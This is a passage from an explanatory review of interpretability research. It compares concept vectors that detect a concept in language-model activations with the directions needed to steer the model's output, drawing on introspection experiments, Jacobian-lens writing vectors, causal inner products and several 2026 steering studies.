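| Claude Opus 4.1 | About two-thirds up | 2 | About 20%, counting only correct concepts | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
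| Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 4 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 of 94 | Average over 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80 of 94 | Average over 3.5 to 6 | 3.6% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | Average over 7 to 10 | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 of 126 | Average over 7 to 10 | 4.3% | 0 of 50 |

The Qwen and Llama results come from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which tested 821 concepts and counted only coherent replies. The layers shown have the highest and lowest detection rates. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

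Layer 30 is about a third of the way through Qwen, much earlier than the best layer in Claude. Part of the difference may come from what the studies count. Lindsey requires the model to name the right concept, and Qwen did that most often at layer 70 (13.9%), about three-quarters of the way through. In Llama, however, both rates peaked at layer 30.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a similar split in Gemma. Detection peaked when the researchers added the vector at middle layers. To test naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then had it complete the sentence with the concept. The model named the concept correctly more often when the vector was added towards the late layers. A bread vector added at a late layer can push the model directly towards the word "bread", whereas saying "yes" to report a detection requires further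 processing.

Some of that processing happens at layer 45. Replacing the output of that layer's MLP with its average from unsteered runs lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. The researchers traced part of the mechanism to features in layers 45 to 61 that promote the answer "No" by default. Features just after the injection layer respond to the added vector and suppress these "No" features. A vector added near the end of the model would miss much of this sequence.

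Training also affects the detection and false-alarm rates. Gemma without chat training gave false alarms in 42.3% of control trials, about as often as it reported real injections. In the chat model, projecting out the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Even when control trials produce no false alarms, a model that says it notices an injected thought may not have noticed it, because the added vector might make the model agree with anything. Lindsey found no such tendency on unrelated yes-or-no questions. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original and found that the tendency depends on the layer. At many layers, the steered model was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At layer 30 of Qwen, with a strength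 of 6, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies. It said yes more often about its own injected thoughts than to any control question at that layer, but only the excess over the controls is good evidence of detection.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the reply. Detection hardly changed at any layer. Mentions of the concept fell sharply when the vector was added at layers 50 to 90, but not at layers 20 to 40. This fits the trade-off, because steering at an early layer leaves many later layers in which attention can carry the concept from the prompt to the reply. Steering at a late layer leaves few, so it has to act on the reply's own tokens.

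The best layer can also differ between tasks, even with the same model and vectors. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researcher puts an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude normally calls it an accident, but adding the bread vector to the activations before that word often makes Claude accept it as intended. This worked best slightly over halfway through the model. Adding the vector two-thirds of the way up, where Claude was best at detecting injected thoughts, did not have this effect.

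## Why a direction that reads a concept may not produce it

A concept vector can detect a concept reliably and still have almost no effect on what the model writes. To detect the concept, the vector only needs activations with the concept to lie further along it than activations without it. For steering to work, moving the activations along the vector must also change the words that the remaining layers produce. We can test whether it does by working out which change to the activations would make the model write a particular word, then checking whether the concept vector points in a similar direction.

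### The writing vector

The writing vector of a word is the direction that, added at a given layer, most raises the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Gangloff derives it from the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The derivation has five steps:

1. The model divides its final activation h by the root mean square of its entries, rms(h), and multiplies each entry by a learned weight from a list g. The word's logit is the dot product of the result with the word's output vector w. This equals (g ⊙ w) · h / rms(h), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
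2. Adding a small vector δ at an earlier layer changes h by about Jδ and barely changes rms(h). J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how fast each entry of h rises with each entry of the earlier activation.
3. J differs between texts and tokens, so we average it over many texts. Within each text, we average over every pair of a token that receives δ and the same or a later token where we measure the effect. The average, J̄, is the Jacobian lens.
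4. The logit therefore changes by about (g ⊙ w) · J̄δ / rms(h). This equals J̄ᵀ(g ⊙ w) · δ / rms(h), where J̄ᵀ is J̄ with its rows and columns swapped.
5. Among all vectors δ of the same length, the one along J̄ᵀ(g ⊙ w) gives the largest dot product. That direction is the writing vector.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the logit of "wedding" is the second number of the final activation. Suppose also that the later layers add twice the first number to the second and change nothing else. Raising the first number by 1 before those layers then raises the logit by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 1, so the writing vector points along (2,1). A concept vector along (1,−2) might separate wedding texts from others perfectly, but adding it would leave the logit unchanged.

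Averaging removes what is specific to one context. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it as a way to isolate the model's general tendency to output a word. Including later tokens matters because models often retrieve information before it is needed. In an example from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a sentence begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", several tokens before it can output the word.

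The lens works only for single tokens, so for a name such as "metric space" Gangloff uses the first token. According to the review, an average Jacobian is also probably noisy, and the noise probably harms steering more than reading. In Gangloff's models, though, the writing vectors worked as intended, typically raising the log-probability of the name itself more than that of any other token in the vocabulary.

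### Strength times cosine

Adding a concept vector at strength α moves the activation along the writing vector by α times the cosine between the two vectors. If the linear approximation holds, only this movement affects the name's logit. With a cosine of 0.02, the concept vector needs 50 times the strength of the writing vector to raise the logit equally, and with a cosine of 0.01, it needs 100 times.

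Gangloff measured these cosines for 136 mathematical concepts and 48 emotions in two reasoning models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Another measure, the identification rate, is how often a concept vector is closer to the writing vector of its own name than to those of 11 other concepts from the same group. Guessing would give a rate of 8%.

| | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, mathematics (median) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
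| Cosine, emotions (mean) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Typical size of the cosine for unrelated directions | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Identification rate, mathematics | 36% | 28% |
| Identification rate, emotions | 75% | 78% |

The identification rates cover only concepts with single-token names, so the gap doesn't come from using the first token of a longer name to stand in for the whole name. However, only 15 of the mathematical concepts have single-token names. The texts should also have given the mathematical concepts an advantage, since many of the mathematical texts named their concept and none of the emotional texts did.

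The emotion vectors are also nearly perpendicular to their writing vectors. Their cosines are several times larger than expected by chance, but a cosine of 0.09 is still an angle of 85 degrees, and emotion vectors still need 11 to 18 times the strength.

To see how these small cosines relate to the models' output, Gangloff added each vector while running the models on fixed texts, then ranked all tokens by how much their log-probability rose. The table gives the median rank of the name, or of its first token, at strengths of 0.36 and 0.55.

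| Vector added | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing vector | 1 | 1 |
| Emotion | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concept named by a common word, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical concept | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. Across 48 mathematical concepts, those with higher cosines tended to have better ranks, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.85 between the cosine and the logarithm of the rank. The ten concepts with the highest cosines, which were similar to the cosines for emotions, had median ranks of 13 in the smaller model and 131 in the larger one. The linear approximation therefore predicts fairly well which vectors will promote their own names.

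### When the reading changes but the text does not

A vector might still make the model write about a concept without naming it. To test this, Gangloff steered at 15 strengths from 0.005 to 2, then ran the finished text through the model again without steering and took its reading. On texts about a specific structure, adding its parent's vector raised the parent's reading only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 in the larger model and between 0.36 and 0.55 in the smaller one.

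Weaker pushes had no clear effect, and by 0.85 the text had become incoherent. A push of −1.3 should have lowered the parent's reading but raised it by 28 to 209 standard deviations. Readings for many other concepts also rose, so the increase was a sign of broken text rather than of text about the parent.

Within the useful range, steering changed the readings much more than the text. Gangloff used another language model to judge whether each steered text or an unsteered one was more about the concept. To check that this judge could detect real content, Gangloff inserted one sentence about the concept, without naming it, into answers to prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?". This raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge chose the edited text often enough for a net score of +0.33, where 0 means no preference. Steering at 0.55 raised the reading more, by 0.21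 standard deviations, but the net score was at most +0.01. The judge rated the two texts the same in 95% to 98% of comparisons.

Steering had some effect where the concept was already relevant. In the smaller model's texts about a specific structure, the parent's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words without steering. Adding the parent's vector raised this rate to 0.69 at strength 0.36 and to 0.73 at strength 0.55, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.43 and 0.33. The judge didn't detect the effect of adding the vector, but this means little because on these texts it also failed to detect inserted sentences that didn't name the parent. Clamping the reading and spreading the steering over several layers didn't increase the judge's rating of how much the text was about the concept either.

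By contrast, emotion vectors had large effects on Claude's behaviour at much lower strengths, though the comparison is rough because the models, layers and outcomes all differ. The "desperate" vector could also change what Claude did without showing in its prose, so promoting a name is too narrow a test of steering.

### Does the next word explain the difference?

Gangloff suggests that adding a concept vector can make a model express the concept only to the extent that the concept affects which words are most likely to come next. The tone of an emotional text affects almost every following word. In a mathematical text, the next word is often "so" or "therefore", whether the subject is rings or graphs. A concept vector for rings may then separate texts about rings from texts about graphs without containing much that would help the model write about rings.

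This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that vectors often steer better when taken from activations just before the target behaviour. It also fits how the identification rate changes with depth. Near the end of the 32-billion-parameter model, where activations are closest to the next word, the rate for single-token mathematical names rises to 82%, close to the 88% for emotions.

But Gangloff hasn't tested the explanation directly. If it is right, vectors for techniques with a distinctive vocabulary, such as induction with its "base case", should steer better than vectors for other concepts, and steering should have more effect where the next word could name a mathematical object. Another test would be to build the vectors from tokens just before a concept's name.

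Sampling noise can't explain the gap. Vectors built from separate halves of the texts have a reliability of about 0.70, which would shrink a cosine by only about 16%. Unfamiliar names may explain part of it. In the smaller model, concepts with common names such as "ring" had ranks only about three times worse than those of emotions, while concepts with technical names ranked far worse. In the larger model, even concepts with common names ranked far behind emotions, so unfamiliar names aren't the whole explanation.

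The writing vector isn't a good substitute for the concept vector either. Gangloff found that it reads its concept only weakly, about a paragraph before the model writes the name.

### One concept, two representations

A concept can need different directions for reading and steering even if the model represents it in a perfectly linear way. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the model's final step, where the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Here λ is the vector for the context and γ is the vector for the word. A concept such as male versus female has a direction in each space:

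- The word direction is the difference shared by pairs such as "king" and "queen". If the next word must be one of the two, the dot product of λ with this direction determines the odds, so this is the direction for reading.
- The context direction is the difference between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it makes female words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts such as language, so this is the direction for steering.

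Suppose the word direction for female is (1,0) and the one for French is (1,1). Adding (1,0) to the context raises the scores for both female and French by 1. Adding (1,−1) raises the score for female by 1 and leaves French unchanged. The best direction for steering therefore has a cosine of only 0.71 with the one for reading.

The cosine between the reading and steering directions depends on the choice of coordinates. If we multiply the second number of every word vector by 10 and divide the second number of every context vector by 10, the dot products between words and contexts stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the steering direction becomes (1, −0.1), and the cosine rises to 0.995. Training depends on these vectors only through the predictions, so it gives us no reason to prefer either set of coordinates.

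Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product of two word directions with a causal inner product, which makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. They estimate it as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀC⁻¹γ′

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying a word direction by C⁻¹ converts it into a context direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same idea as a change of coordinates that puts words and contexts in a shared space.

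In LLaMA-2 7B, the converted directions worked largely as the theory predicts. The model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king". Adding the converted direction from male to female made "queen" the most likely continuation and eventually removed "king" from the top five. It did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

A low cosine in Gangloff's results therefore doesn't show that the two vectors represent different concepts, because a mean difference is a difference between context vectors, while a writing vector comes from a word's output vector. Researchers can still use the cosine to tell how strongly they must steer, because they measure steering strength by ordinary length in the model's own coordinates. Applying the causal inner product to the vectors for mathematical concepts would require extending it, since Park and colleagues don't cover intermediate layers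 and define concepts by pairs of words, and "group" has no obvious counterpart.

### Readable but apparently unused

A model may also represent a concept without using it for the decision researchers want to change. People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after a settled one, a pattern called the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether the distinction between open and settled outcomes affects a model's decisions in the same way.

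In one experiment, researchers built a vector at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts by subtracting the mean activation for open outcomes from the mean for settled ones. The vector's readings separated settled from open outcomes on new prompts, including 40 pairs written by a different model, but less strongly on prompts that asked for a decision. The researchers then added the vector at the last token while Gemma answered 648 prompts asking for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5.

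| Multiplier | Mean change in wager | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero for both outcomes at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly with steering in either direction, but opposite directions should have had opposite effects if the vector controlled the wager. Without steering, readings didn't predict decisions either. Within matched pairs, the difference in readings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers.

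Walsh and Barkett conclude that a readable representation need not control behaviour. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models they tested didn't clearly show the human realization effect even without steering, so there may have been no effect for the vector to control. The steering may also have been too weak. When they asked Gemma to label each outcome as realized or on paper, a multiplier of +100 raised the share labelled "realized" only from 14.0% to 19.8%. A vector that barely changes answers about the concept itself is unlikely to change a wager that depends on the concept indirectly.

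*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a clearer failure in Gemma 2 2B. A mean difference perfectly separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from questions about real ones. Adding it should have made the model more likely to say that it didn't know, but the model refused less and made up more answers. The words this vector promoted had no common theme, which suggests that it reflected differences in how the questions were written.

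The mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction built from the output vectors of words such as "cannot". However, the same study found that such cosines were near chance whether or not the behaviour could be steered. This is compatible with Gangloff's results, which relate the cosine to the rank of one particular word. A behaviour can change through many words, and a single cosine doesn't capture them all.

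### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The writing vector averages over contexts, but the effect of a push also depends on the text the model is currently continuing. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split this effect into three factors. For a small push v, the change in the total probability of the concept's words is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

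J is now the Jacobian from the current activation to the logits, and r is 1 for words tied to the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

- Capacity, σ(Jv), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. It is low if the later layers mostly ignore the direction.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), is how easily the concept's total probability can change in this context. If that probability is p, it equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 when p is 10% but only 0.01 when p is 0.01%.
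- Alignment, corr(r, Jv), is how well the push favours the concept's words over others. If it is negative, the push makes them less likely.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using mean differences for 50 concepts in 16,000 contexts. The steering effect was 84% smaller in the bottom quarter of cases for capacity than in the top quarter, and 95% smaller for responsiveness. Low alignment could reverse the effect. For tiny pushes, it follows from the arithmetic that a low factor means a small effect if the other two stay the same. The experiment shows that the formula still works for pushes large enough to be useful.

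Responsiveness may explain why Gangloff's vectors had a visible effect only in texts where the concept was already relevant. If "ring" has a probability of one in 100 million after a question about the number of seconds in a week, raising its logit by 5 makes it about 148 times more likely, but its probability is still less than two in a million. Shafran and Geva found that while the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words already in the top 2.5%. Steering with random directions produced the same pattern, so this limit seems to come mainly from the context rather than from the vector.

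The best direction also changes with the context. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective local direction for the same concept in different texts, and in most models the cosines between these directions stayed below 0.2. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. A single fixed vector therefore can't be the best direction in every context, whether it comes from a mean difference or from the average Jacobian.

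Mean differences still compare well with probes, with 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with the highest capacity, the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of that gain only brought the probes up to the mean difference's steering score.

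Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering across a series of directions ranging from a strongly whitened difference to the plain mean difference. They scaled each steering push to have the same side effect on neutral text. In three models, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, as the distinction between filters and patterns would suggest.

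When used to steer truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked 27% to 56% better. Most of that improvement disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering, so the choice of texts may have mattered more than the choice of direction.

They also found that context had a large effect when they steered the models towards saying "I don't know". Steering raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where the models kept repeating the same wrong answer. The vector was the same in both cases, but the models already favoured an answer more firmly in the second.

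### Optimised vectors and mean differences

All these calculations treat the effect of a push as roughly linear. Hewitt challenges two assumptions that Chris Olah set out in a 2024 note on interpretability at Anthropic. The first is that a longer vector represents more of the same feature, but one of Hewitt's vectors steers for a different task at each of four strengths. The second is that the sum of two vectors represents both features together, but two of his vectors steer for an unrelated third task when added.

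One could object that these vectors don't represent features in the way a mean difference does, since Hewitt trained them to have such effects. He replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. He asks anyone who considers mean differences more natural to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. He also accepts that the model may use some directions linearly.

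A natural push could be defined as one that moves the model between states it normally occupies. Adding v at full length does this on average. A trained vector doesn't have to, and an optimiser can search thousands of dimensions for a direction with unusual effects. The definition has limits, because an average may not resemble any activation the model produces, and a push several times as long as v goes well beyond the average activation with the concept.

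Some results with untrained vectors do support Hewitt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* steered Gemma in two opposite directions for each pair of concepts that the model was good at detecting when injected. In 23.3% of these pairs, both directions made the model report an injected thought, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts it usually missed. A linear detector would respond to only one of the two directions. Gangloff's strongest pushes failed similarly, since subtracting a concept sharply raised its reading instead of lowering it.

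The effect of steering in directions near a mean difference looks more regular at moderate strengths. Gangloff tested this with vectors that used generic mathematics as the contrast. Turning the steering direction by 30 degrees kept about 90% of the effect on the reading, and the effect fell by half at 45 to 60 degrees. A linear effect would fall with the cosine, to 87% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. The test measured readings rather than the content of the text, so the model's words may have changed less smoothly.

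The emotion experiments with Claude are the best evidence that reading and steering with a difference-of-means direction can give consistent results. The readings predicted how steering would change Claude's preferences, and steering in opposite directions along the "desperate" vector had opposite effects on its behaviour. Vectors with arbitrary effects would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, stronger steering didn't always produce more of the same behaviour.

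Hewitt's result and the emotion results are therefore compatible. A mean difference can have a predictable effect over a limited range of strengths, even if the same model contains other directions whose effects vary greatly with strength. One could test how close those directions are to a mean difference by starting Hewitt's optimisation from the mean difference and measuring how far the vector must turn before a change in strength switches the task.
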